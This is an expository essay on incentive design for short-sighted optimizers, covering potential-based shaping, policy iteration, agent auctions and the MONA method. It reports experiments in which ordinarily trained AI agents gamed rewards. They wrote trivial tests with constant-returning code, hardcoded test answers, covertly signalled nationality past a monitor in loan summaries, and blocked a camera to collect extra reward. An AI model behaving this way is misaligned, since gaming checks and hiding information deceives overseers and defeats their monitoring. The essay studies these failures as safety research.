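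A designer can also deal with an unknown β by splitting the task into steps. Kleinberg and Oren consider a task that takes 75 units of effort and earns a reward worth 100 at the end, for a population whose β ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Only a quarter of people complete it as a single step. If the designer splits it into a step requiring 25 units of effort and then one requiring 50, half do. With four well-chosen steps, 71% do, and nobody gives up partway. *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (2023) addresses the harder problem of dividing a graph of tasks for two types of people at once.

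These theorems apply to a simplified model of a person. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) describes the model as empirically well motivated but says it omits some known features of how people change their plans.

### When the designer does not know what the task is worth

The twofold bound limits how much more the designer must offer to get people to the goal. It assumes that the designer knows every task and its cost, and that the goal is worth reaching. The same fines and reward will lead everyone to a worthless goal just as reliably.

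The bound also doesn't cover the wholly myopic case, where β = 0. In Kleinberg and Oren's model, people discount the reward even when they receive it immediately after the last task, so the necessary reward grows without limit as β approaches 0. At 0, as Albers and Kraft note, the person ignores every reward and takes only steps that cost nothing. A myopic optimizer therefore needs a payment that counts as part of the present step, but its designer doesn't have to estimate β because the designer set it to 0.

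Not knowing β can do less harm than not knowing what an investment is worth. Suppose an investment is known to cost 50. If the designer knows that it is worth 100, a payment of 50 makes everyone invest, whatever their β. Now suppose the designer knows that β is 0 but doesn't know whether the investment is worth 100 or nothing. A payment above 50 wastes 50 if the investment is worthless, and a payment below 50 forgoes a gain of 50 if it isn't. No payment is right in both cases, and the loss can't be limited to a fixed multiple of the best possible result, because that result is zero when the investment is worthless.

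The designer's existing knowledge limits the loss. If the worth lies between 80 and 120 and the cost can be anything, a myopic optimizer that receives a subsidy of 100 loses at most 20 on any one decision. If a person knows the worth, and the designer knows that the person's β is 0.7, the right subsidy lies between 24 and 36, and a subsidy of 30 keeps the loss to at most 6.

When the designer knows the cost is 50, a subsidy can lead a person with even a little foresight to the right choice. Suppose a person with a β of 0.01 knows whether the investment is worth 100 or nothing. With a payment of 49.5, that person invests if it is worth 100, since 49.5 + 1 is more than 50, and refuses if it is worthless. A person with a β of 0 makes the same choice in both cases unless the designer varies the payment with the investment's value.

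## Can the long-run value be learned or priced by a market instead of known by the designer?

A designer doesn't have to know in advance what an investment is worth. The value must still reach the optimizer as immediate reward, but it can come from records of past earnings or from the bids of prospective buyers of the machine. The values of 60 for Good and 50 for Worn came from solving the Bellman equation, which requires a complete description of the task, but someone can also find them without knowing the equation.

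### Keeping accounts

Suppose the designer knows nothing about how the machine wears and only records what it earns. A myopic optimizer runs the machine whatever its condition. These records give the value of each state under this policy, 28 for Good and 20 for Worn. The designer then pays the optimizer the discounted value of the state it leaves the machine in, 25.2 for Good and 18 for Worn.

Maintaining a Good machine now brings 6 + 25.2 = 31.2, while running it brings 10 + 18 = 28. Repairing a Worn machine brings 21.2, while running it brings 20. The optimizer therefore starts to maintain and repair, even though the payments are based on the record of a bad policy. Later accounts show values of 60 and 50, and its behaviour stays the same when payments are based on those figures.

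This procedure is *policy iteration*. Write Vᵖ(s) for the long-run value of state s when the system follows policy p, and Qᵖ(s, a) for the value of taking action a once and following p from then on. According to the *policy improvement theorem*, if a new policy q satisfies

Qᵖ(s, q(s)) ≥ Vᵖ(s) in every state s,

then V^q(s) ≥ Vᵖ(s) in every state as well. To see why, let the system follow q for one step and p afterwards. By assumption, it loses nothing. Letting it follow q for a second step loses nothing either, for the same reason, and so on for as many steps as one likes. If the best available q improves on p nowhere, then Vᵖ already satisfies the Bellman equation and p is optimal. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies, so the improvements must end at an optimal one.

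A myopic optimizer that receives γVᵖ(s′) on top of its own reward maximizes exactly Qᵖ(s, a), so it finds the better policy by itself. The designer only has to keep Vᵖ up to date as the policy changes.

Close decisions may need more than one round. On the day of the rush order, when running a Good machine earns 14, running looks better than maintaining under the first set of payments, 32 to 31.2. Under the second set, maintaining is correctly rated higher, 60 to 59. Decisions that depend on distant rewards take even more rounds. In Murphy's line of cells, suppose the agent begins by always moving away from the goal, and changes its action only for a strict improvement. Every cell then has a measured value of zero. In the first round, the agent changes its action only in the cell next to the goal, because entering the goal brings an immediate reward. It changes its action in the cell behind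 that one in the second round, and in a cell ten steps from the goal in the tenth.

The theorem assumes that the designer has a value for every state, including states that the current policy never reaches. If the machine starts out Worn and the optimizer always runs it, the accounts contain no entry for Good. A designer who treats the missing entry as zero will pay 18 for leaving the machine Worn and nothing for repairing it. To learn the missing value, somebody has to pay for one repair without knowing whether it is worthwhile, and then watch what the machine earns. This experiment is cheap for a machine, but it is a poor way to learn the value of avoiding an accident that nobody could recover from.

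In policy iteration, the designer uses earlier records to set the payment for ending in Good before the optimizer acts. The designer could instead wait and reward each action with all the discounted earnings that followed it. The optimizer would still maximize a single reward, but that reward would be the long-run sum, so training would favour the same plans as ordinary far-sighted training. The same can happen when an overseer's approval depends on outcomes, which matters for safety.

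### Estimating values with a network

Large tasks have too many states for separate accounts, so a neural network estimates the value of each state from its features. It need not wait for the whole future either. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the training procedure shifts the estimate V(s) part of the way towards r + γV(s′). The gap between the two,

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

is the shaped reward with V as the potential. In *actor-critic* methods, one component, the critic, learns V, while another, the actor, learns which actions to take. In the simplest version, the gap is the actor's only signal. With estimates of 28 and 20, for example, repairing a Worn machine gives −4 + 25.2 − 20 = 1.2, so the actor becomes more likely to repair. The actor can be wholly short-sighted because the critic supplies the estimate of what comes later.

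The estimate can also come from other tasks. Zou and colleagues train a network on many related tasks, such as different mazes, and split its output into the value of the state and the advantage of each action. On a new maze, the value part serves as the potential, either unchanged or with further adaptation while the agent learns. The tasks must share the same states but can have different actions. Because the potential comes from experience of the training mazes, it will be poor for a maze unlike them.

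For language models, the state is usually a half-finished solution. A *step-level reward model*, also called a process reward model, scores each step of the reasoning. Setlur and colleagues score a step by how much it raises the prover's chance of reaching a correct answer. Such scores can be estimated by having the prover finish the solution many times from before the step and many times from after it. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed from before the step and 12 of 16 from after it, the step earns 0.25. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, with the chance of success as the potential.

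The designer needs to be able to check final answers but doesn't need to know which steps are good. The prover works that out by playing out the future many times. With 16 attempts on each side, the standard error of that 0.25 is about 0.17, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 175 attempts on each side. That is feasible for a mathematics problem, which a model can restart at any line, but a company can't restart a research programme from the same month 175 times.

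### Rough judgements can be enough for a far-sighted learner

A designer can also use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to compare states. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, did this for simulated robot arms on tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. The arm received a reward only while the object was in its goal position. Given two pictures of the scene and a short description of the goal, the model picked the picture that showed more progress. A second network learned scores that fitted these choices, and these scores, rescaled to between 0 and 0.9, became the potentials.

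Only 48% to 75% of the model's choices were right, depending on the task, and always picking the same position would have scored 49.5%. Yet the shaping sped up learning on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where the model did no better than that baseline. On the button task, where 59.4% of the choices were right, the arm learned faster than it did with a hand-designed reward that used the exact positions of the gripper and the button. When the scores were added directly to the reward instead of being used as potentials, the errors hindered learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

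Poor labels helped partly because many of the errors cancelled out. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time. Because the pictures came in random order, this bias did not favour any state, and the network could still learn from the remaining choices.

The arm was also far-sighted, so it could overcome errors that did not cancel. Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with an artificial labeller whose accuracy they could set, and the arm still learned to open a door when every label was wrong. A myopic arm would have moved away from the door for as long as those potentials lasted. The experiments therefore show that easily obtained judgements can speed up a learner that eventually learns from the real reward, which is easier than replacing its foresight.

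### Predicting which research is worth doing

Often the results arrive too late to help, so the designer has to rely on somebody's prediction. A research proposal, for example, takes months of work now, and any benefits come later. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The task requires only a ranking, which the designer needs to know even for the weak version of the subsidy argument.

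Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, and four researchers read each proposal. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before any discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals matched 53% of the time. If they were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 62% of the time. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, but agreement on judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%. When the researcher was confident and also saw a gap of at least two points between the proposals, agreement was 83% for proposals on the same question and 79% for proposals on different questions.

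Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs with confident judgements and wide gaps. Other researchers' scores matched the preferred answer on an estimated 77% of these pairs, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is only narrowly above chance. The other models' scores were indistinguishable from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked with the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

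Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it came with, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

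Fable 5's 60% accuracy is almost the same as that of the labels on the robot's button task, but it would be much less useful for setting a subsidy. The robot's potentials combined many comparisons, and its own experience corrected them. A research proposal gets one decision, and a myopic researcher would have no later experience to correct a wrong payment.

Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones succeeded, so even the 77% measures only how well one expert predicts another. Experts who follow the same fashion could agree closely and still be wrong.

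Two other studies separate judging research in advance from learning as it proceeds. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a new paper, propose five inexpensive experiments and predict the results. The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment they chose as best was better than the one they wrote first.

Models do much better when they get results as they work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them run a series of experiments, drawing conclusions from each before designing the next. They compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert on the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the expert's score with less than half the computing time for experiments (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Opus 5.5 is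 newer than the models in the TASTE comparison, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of feedback. They do suggest that a designer should buy early results where possible before setting a large payment.

### Selling the machine

There is another way to get a value for the machine, which is to put it up for sale. Suppose that each owner keeps it for one step. The owner buys it in state s for Φ(s), takes an action, collects the reward and sells it in state s′ for Φ(s′). If money from the sale counts γ times its face value, the owner's profit is

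R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is exactly the reward from potential-based shaping. The resale price acts as the subsidy, so nobody has to pay the owner to maintain the machine. At prices of 60 and 50, an owner who maintains a Good machine breaks even, while one who runs it loses 5. Pigou's tenant farmer would have looked after the land to the end if able to sell it at a price that reflected its condition.

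A myopic owner cares about the resale price only if the money arrives within the same step. So either the next buyer must pay immediately, or the training procedure must credit the sale to the action that led to it. Then no owner has to think beyond the next sale.

The prices don't have to be right at the start. Suppose they begin at 28 for a Good machine and 20 for a Worn one, the values of always running the machine. A buyer who plans to maintain a Good machine and then sell it at 28 can pay up to 6 + 25.2 = 31.2, and competition raises the price to that amount. Likewise, the price of a Worn machine rises to 21.2. In the next round the prices reach 34.08 and 24.08. The bidders are carrying out value iteration, which takes 33 rounds to bring the price of a Good machine within 1 of its true value. But the difference between the two prices, which determines the subsidy, reaches its final value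 of 10 after one round.

Prices also adjust to news that a fixed subsidy doesn't account for. If buyers learn that the machine will go for scrap tomorrow, they will bid nothing for it, whatever its condition. Today's owner then runs it hard, which is the right choice. The designer doesn't have to hear the news or remember to set the final potential to zero.

### Agents that buy and sell the right to act

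Computer scientists have used this idea since the 1980s. In John Holland's *bucket brigade*, many simple rules bid for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to the winner of the previous step. A rule that sets up a profitable situation therefore earns money from its successor, even if the final reward comes many steps later. Jürgen Schmidhuber added the requirement that no transaction create or destroy money.

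*Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes a system called Hayek, built along these lines. Agents that ran out of money left the system, and new ones could enter only if they had a higher expected payoff than their direct competitors. The price of using an agent came to approximate the future reward from using it. Hayek solved harder block-stacking puzzles than earlier learning programs had. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes a later version that learned to solve arbitrary puzzles of this kind efficiently, but the designer had still supplied part of the foresight through simple features and intermediate rewards.

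Baum observed that an agent should bid the action value Q* of its own action. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to prove that a system of this kind has an equilibrium in which agents do so. They assign one action to each agent and hold a *Vickrey auction* in every state, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent does best by bidding what winning is worth, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays.

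If each agent already knew its Q*, the auction would select the best action at once. To remove the need for that knowledge, Chang and colleagues define the value of winning as the immediate reward plus the discounted highest bid in the next state. With these payoffs, it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid Q*, so no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. In the machine example, the agent for maintaining a Good machine would bid 60 and the agent for running it would bid 55. The maintenance agent wins, pays 55, and receives the immediate reward of 6 plus the discounted next bid of 54, for a profit of 5.

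Payments in this scheme don't balance, since the agent that sold the Good machine received 60 while the buyer paid only 55. A buyer can bid far more than a state is worth without paying that amount, and the inflated bid misleads the agents that act earlier. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. The scheme also allows bad equilibria. If winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, it is an equilibrium for the first to bid 100 and the second to bid 0, because the second values winning more but would have to pay 100 to win.

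Their remedy is to create at least two copies of every agent. Since the copies value winning equally, the top two bids are equal at the equilibrium where everyone bids Q*. The winner then pays what the previous winner receives. In the example, the agent for maintaining the machine pays 60, so its profit falls to 0, the same as the shaped reward with Φ = V*. Each agent can then learn from its immediate profit alone, and the group still maximizes long-run reward.

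The theorem guarantees that this equilibrium exists, but not that learning agents will reach it. Chang and colleagues tested whether they would in a line of six positions with a single reward of 0.8 at the far end. Without copies, none of the three payment rules they tried led the agents to the best policy. Under two of the rules, bids fell close to zero, so almost none of the final reward was passed back along the line. Under the third, a bubble formed, and the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right. With copies, the best results came from a rule under which the winner paid the previous winner the second-highest bid.

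The method also worked in a larger task, where agents rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits until a classifier could recognize them. The average score was 0.933 out of 1. *Economy of Minds* now applies Baum's design to language models. Its agents share an underlying model, but each has its own prompt, bid and wealth. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the researchers have used it for tasks including mathematics, finance and hardware design.

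### What buyers cannot see

An owner can earn a higher price by maintaining a machine only if buyers can tell that it was maintained. If they can't see its condition before they buy it, they will pay the same for a Good machine as for a Worn one, so a myopic owner has no reason to maintain it. Buyers will realize this and expect every machine to be Worn, so the price settles at 20, the value of running a Worn machine forever. Their expectation is correct, and no single owner can do better by repairing a machine.

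Jeremy Stein described a similar trap in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In his model, managers who care about today's share price raise current earnings at the expense of larger future ones. Investors expect this and allow for it when they value the company, but managers do it anyway because investors would take an honest report of lower earnings as a sign of a worse company.

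Partial information helps only if it is fairly reliable. Suppose an inspection reveals the machine's condition with probability p, and otherwise buyers assume it is Good. With prices of 60 and 50, selling a Good machine instead of a Worn one then brings an extra 9p on average. A repair reduces the owner's immediate reward by 6, so it is worthwhile only if p is above about two thirds. If p is lower, the owner does better trying to pass off a Worn machine as Good. The present-biased owner likewise repaired the machine only when β was above about 0.67, because an inspection that fails a third of the time weakens the incentive to repair as much as undervaluing the future by a third.

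In an auction among AI agents, the buyers see only what the designer includes in the state, so they can't account for hidden damage that the state omits. Their bids also can't reflect a harm that never affects any agent's reward, just as the price of a factory need not reflect the smoke its neighbours breathe.

### Where the foresight ends up

These methods show that the designer doesn't need to know the value beforehand, but something other than the myopic optimizer must still connect today's action with later results. In policy iteration, the set of accounts does this, though it can describe only futures that resemble the past. Actor-critic methods store the same information in the critic. For a mathematical proof in progress, the model that repeatedly completes the proof makes the connection, while the reviewer of a research proposal has to make it unaided. In the auction, the prices produced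 by the whole chain of sales provide the connection, even though no participant looks beyond the next sale.

Instead of calculating the long-run value, the designer must set up the learning process or market that produces it. That still requires a reward that counts what matters, a discount factor, and a description of the state that includes the effects of today's action. Someone must also be willing to try actions whose value nobody has measured yet. A mistake in any of these will affect the payments as surely as a wrong value would, and may be harder to notice because no one has written down a figure to check.

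## What happened when AI agents were trained on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval?

In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), an overseer supplies the foresight that a myopic agent lacks. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where ordinary reinforcement learning taught agents to cheat, and the MONA agents did not learn to cheat in any of them. In one setting, the cheating returned when approval depended on what happened after the action instead of on a prediction.

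### Approval as a subsidy

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. It is *multi-step* when it takes two or more steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. An agent might first influence how its work will be assessed, then do poor work that passes the assessment. An overseer who looks at each step separately may see nothing wrong.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it gives the first step credit for the later reward that it makes possible. MONA removes this credit. It trains the agent to choose, in each state, the action that maximizes

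R(s, a) + A(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward and A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The approval is a subsidy in the sense used so far. It takes the place of the long-run value that ordinary training would learn from experience.

The overseer can use almost any kind of forecast. People can score actions, a model can learn to imitate their scores, or a team can spend months researching the likely effects of a single action, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. But the overseer must not look at what the action eventually led to. For example, the overseer can give a research agent approval because its proposal looks promising, but rewarding the agent because the finished project produced good results would be outcome-based reward.

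The overseer may still look at the immediate result. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this for agents that operate a computer, where the overseer would see the page that opens after a click. As in potential-based shaping, the overseer then has to foresee only what happens from the next state onward. The overseer also sees the earlier steps, which helps it correct mistakes. If it wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, it can next approve the click that returns to the previous page. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which works out when step-by-step rewards lead agents to the best final outcome, gives another reason to show the overseer the history. A score based only on the latest record can miss earlier evidence that changes what an action is worth.

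### What the agent gains from controlling

Suppose action i leads to state sᵢ, which leads to sᵢ₊₁ and so on. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing this action has an incentive to control sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards too.

The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it maximizes. For an ordinary agent, one such path runs from the action through sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ to the next reward, and longer paths run through every later state. A MONA agent maximizes only the present reward and approval. Both depend on sᵢ, but sᵢ₊₁ affects neither, so no path to them runs through a later state.

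Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has a reason to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look good to a human rater. The theorem also depends on the diagram being right. If the overseer waits five steps before deciding whether to approve, arrows run from those five states to the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control them.

### What perfect approval would achieve

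Two further theorems describe MONA with idealized approval. If the approval equals V*, the optimal long-run value of the next state, the agent behaves optimally, as a myopic optimizer does with V* as the potential. If the approval equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, by the policy improvement theorem, whereas an agent that perfectly imitated the expert would only match it.

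In both theorems, "optimal" and "as well as" refer to the reward that the designer wrote down. As with shaping, any loophole in that reward carries over, so approval equal to V* would teach even a myopic agent to exploit the loophole. An overseer who wants to prevent reward hacking therefore has to judge whether an action leads to a desirable future, because accurately forecasting the reward is not enough.

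### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, on Python problems that the researchers had cleaned and extended, with 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The agent first wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote the code. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The agent earned reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini had already learned to solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

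Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary training credited the test-writing step with the later reward for the code, while MONA trained each step only on its own reward. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

Agents given ordinary training scored high on the tests they wrote themselves and low on a separate set of good tests. After about 500 training steps, an agent that had to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed. Later in training, such agents settled on repeating one test and writing code that returned a constant. MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the separate ones. They tried the same cheating strategy during training but did not adopt it, because writing easy tests earned no credit when the code later passed them.

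The overseer's approval added little foresight in this experiment. Ten copies of one correct test would get full marks for validity and correctness, so the scores gave the agent no reason to prefer a varied set. MONA agents wrote varied tests mainly because the model already tended to, and training gave them little reason to stop. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training created a harmful incentive and that myopic training removed it. It is weaker evidence on whether an overseer can teach an agent to make investments it would not otherwise make.

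### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model read an invented loan application, summarized it without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the summary. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

The researchers built the data so that an agent would earn more reward by using nationality. They first marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these labels. They made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicted the label 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it perfectly. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was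 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

In five runs with different seeds, agents trained the ordinary way came close to a perfect score, while their average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. They had learned to signal nationality covertly in the summary. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct label the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored about 0.4 with either nationality, roughly the most an agent could earn by following the rules.

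The monitor had surprisingly little effect on either result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still signalled nationality covertly and did not mention it openly. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely tried doing so openly. As in the coding task, MONA's advantage came from cutting the link between the two steps, and approval contributed little.

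It is less clear how much the cheating depended on coordination between the steps. The researchers gave the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of the original model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model earned nearly as much as the agent, so the summary alone was enough to sway an unsuspecting reader. By the end, it earned only about half as much. This gap suggests that the agent had learned to read its own signals, but it is weak evidence by itself, because the gap was about as large for MONA agents, which had no signals to read and had simply become better at the decision. The better evidence is that the gap grew during ordinary training as the covert strategy improved.

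### A camera that the agent can block

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The researchers wanted the agent to put only one box in the hole, but it earns 1 for each box it pushes in. It also loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that leaves the camera unblocked earns a little under 1. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can put both boxes in the hole and earn a little under 2.

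Here, every move carries a penalty of 0.01 until a box falls in, so immediate reward gives a myopic agent no direction and the overseer has to supply the foresight. The researchers computed a policy that pushes in a single box in the intended way, and used the long-run value of each state under that policy as the approval. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step learned the intended behaviour, while agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera.

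The researchers found the same contrast when they trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, in ten trials for each type of training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from their released data. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA ended with no reward hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

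An agent might avoid a bad strategy only because it has never tried it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera. In all three trials, the agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended strategy in about as many steps as an untrained network needed.

### How accurate must the approval be?

The researchers then made the approval less accurate by adding random noise with standard deviation ε to the values. They also varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. For each combination, they measured how often the agent failed the task, did it as intended or blocked the camera.

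When approval was accurate, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour. As the approval became noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. A longer horizon also made the agent more likely to block the camera, because it could look far enough ahead to benefit from the second box. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without reward hacking.

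The reward sizes help explain why a fully myopic agent needs such accurate approval here. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so a state one step closer to success is worth only 0.01 more. A step forward and a step back therefore differ in value by 0.02. If the noise in each state is independent, an agent comparing those two moves picks the better one about 92% of the time when ε is 0.01, but only about 56% of the time when ε is 0.1. A move that makes the task impossible lowers the value by about 1, so an agent would almost always avoid it at either noise level. An overseer's approval can therefore be accurate enough to prevent disasters but too noisy to guide the agent across the grid. An agent with a horizon of several steps can take the reward of 1 into account without the overseer's help once it gets near the hole.

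An agent trained with no approval needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided reward hacking better than an agent trained with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9).

In practice, a designer can't read a safe horizon from such a chart, because drawing it requires knowing which behaviour is reward hacking. The researchers used see-through boxes to vary whether it took one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before agents began to block the camera. A designer who doesn't know what the easiest hack looks like has to guess how many steps it takes and leave a margin.

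### Approval that depends on outcomes

In the loan task, the researchers tried a seemingly sensible way to automate approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the summary's approval. The agent being trained was still myopic and could not coordinate with its later self.

Reward hacking returned anyway. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality without telling it to, and changing the nationality in the application again changed the results. Myopic optimization did not help because the immediate reward already included the later outcome, so the agent only had to influence whatever took the next step.

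Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of building approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe by how much the approval depends on what the agent's action actually causes.

| How the overseer sets the approval | What the agent can gain from | How a reward hack can still earn approval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Actions that fit a plan the overseer could carry out | The overseer misjudges the action |
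| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | Actions whose usefulness the overseer can see | The overseer misjudges the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Actions whose usefulness the predictor can see | The predictor foresees a high reward and does not mention that a hack produces it |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | Strategies that the overseer might complete | The agent steers the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
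| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Almost anything that works in the simulator | The hack works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Anything that earns reward | The method is now ordinary reinforcement learning |

The first two approaches both rely on the overseer's prediction, but they assume different later behaviour, which can change an action's value. For example, an overseer who would never repair the machine values keeping it Good at 36, although doing so is worth only 9 if the agent will make repairs. Approval based on the higher figure would make the agent turn down a rush order that it should accept. The researchers expect that predicting the agent's own usefulness is the right choice in many cases, since people can often recognize a good plan that they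 couldn't have made or carried out. They used this kind of approval in the two language-model experiments.

A prediction market is riskier because its traders profit from forecasting the measured result, whatever causes it. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would see a high price and approve the summary without learning why the price was high.

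Several methods that don't require the designer to know long-run value have the same problem. If the final reward has loopholes, they pass the value of those loopholes back to earlier steps. Setlur and colleagues' prover scores a step by finishing the work from there, as the frozen loan model did, and a critic learns from rewards the agent collected. These methods are attractive where a correct answer is easy to check, as in mathematics, but a designer who uses MONA to avoid reward hacking has to give them up and rely on judgement.

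### Replacing exact approval with a learned model

The accurate approval in the camera task came from a policy that already behaved correctly, which a real overseer would not have. Heath, an independent researcher, began to test using a learned model to provide the approval instead. Two simple classifiers, trained on sample episodes, estimated the probability that each action belonged to intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to reward hacking. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second.

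The best of these agents never blocked the camera in testing, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has few chances to cheat. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from them. Longer training could bring back either the missing ability or the reward hacking, so we can't yet conclude from this result whether learned approval is safe.

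### Hacks within a single step

MONA does not protect against reward hacking that takes only one step. In the coding task, some MONA agents wrote functions that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code ultimately removed the advantage of doing this, so the good result depended partly on a conventional fix to the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to deal with. A single action gives an agent fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation than a sequence does, and less time to reach situations no person has experienced. The designer can also make each step too small to do much damage. This argument is plausible when a step is a click or a short message, but weaker when an agent writes thousands of lines of code in one step. A very capable agent might also do serious harm in a step that looks small today.

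The step should therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and too short for the agent to do something unacceptably dangerous. But smaller steps each contribute less to the final result, so the overseer has to detect smaller differences in value, like the 0.02 between a step forward and a step back in the grid.

### A longer horizon can do worse

The camera results suggest that a longer horizon improves performance at some risk. This is usually so, but in an example from Farquhar and colleagues, looking further ahead lowers the total reward. An agent chooses between an upper and a lower path, each three steps long. With a horizon of one step it takes the upper path and earns 91, and with a horizon of two it takes the lower path and earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower would have this effect. The upper path is ahead by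 1 to −1 after one step, the lower path is ahead by 9 to −9 after two, and the third step puts the upper path ahead again.

For the same reason, a short horizon does not rule out long reward hacks. If the first move of a ten-step hack earns a high immediate reward, a short-sighted agent may make it by accident and then favor the next move too. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks, because strategies that look good for long enough but turn out badly are hard to find by chance. They do not prove that this is impossible.

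### Strategies that the overseer cannot foresee

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who recognized it as brilliant only after the game. AlphaGo had learned from the results of games, so it could find moves whose value nobody had predicted. If a MONA agent had played the same move, its overseer would probably have given it low approval, and the agent would have learned not to play it.

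In Go, losing surprising strategies would be a pure loss, because winning is exactly what the designer wants. When the reward is flawed, a surprising strategy that scores well may be a discovery or a reward hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up both, so it is worth using when the designer fears the hacks more than they value the discoveries. In the MONA paper's view, this was not yet the case for most systems when it came out, and it recommended closer monitoring first. It made an exception for properties where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable, since ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade the monitor.

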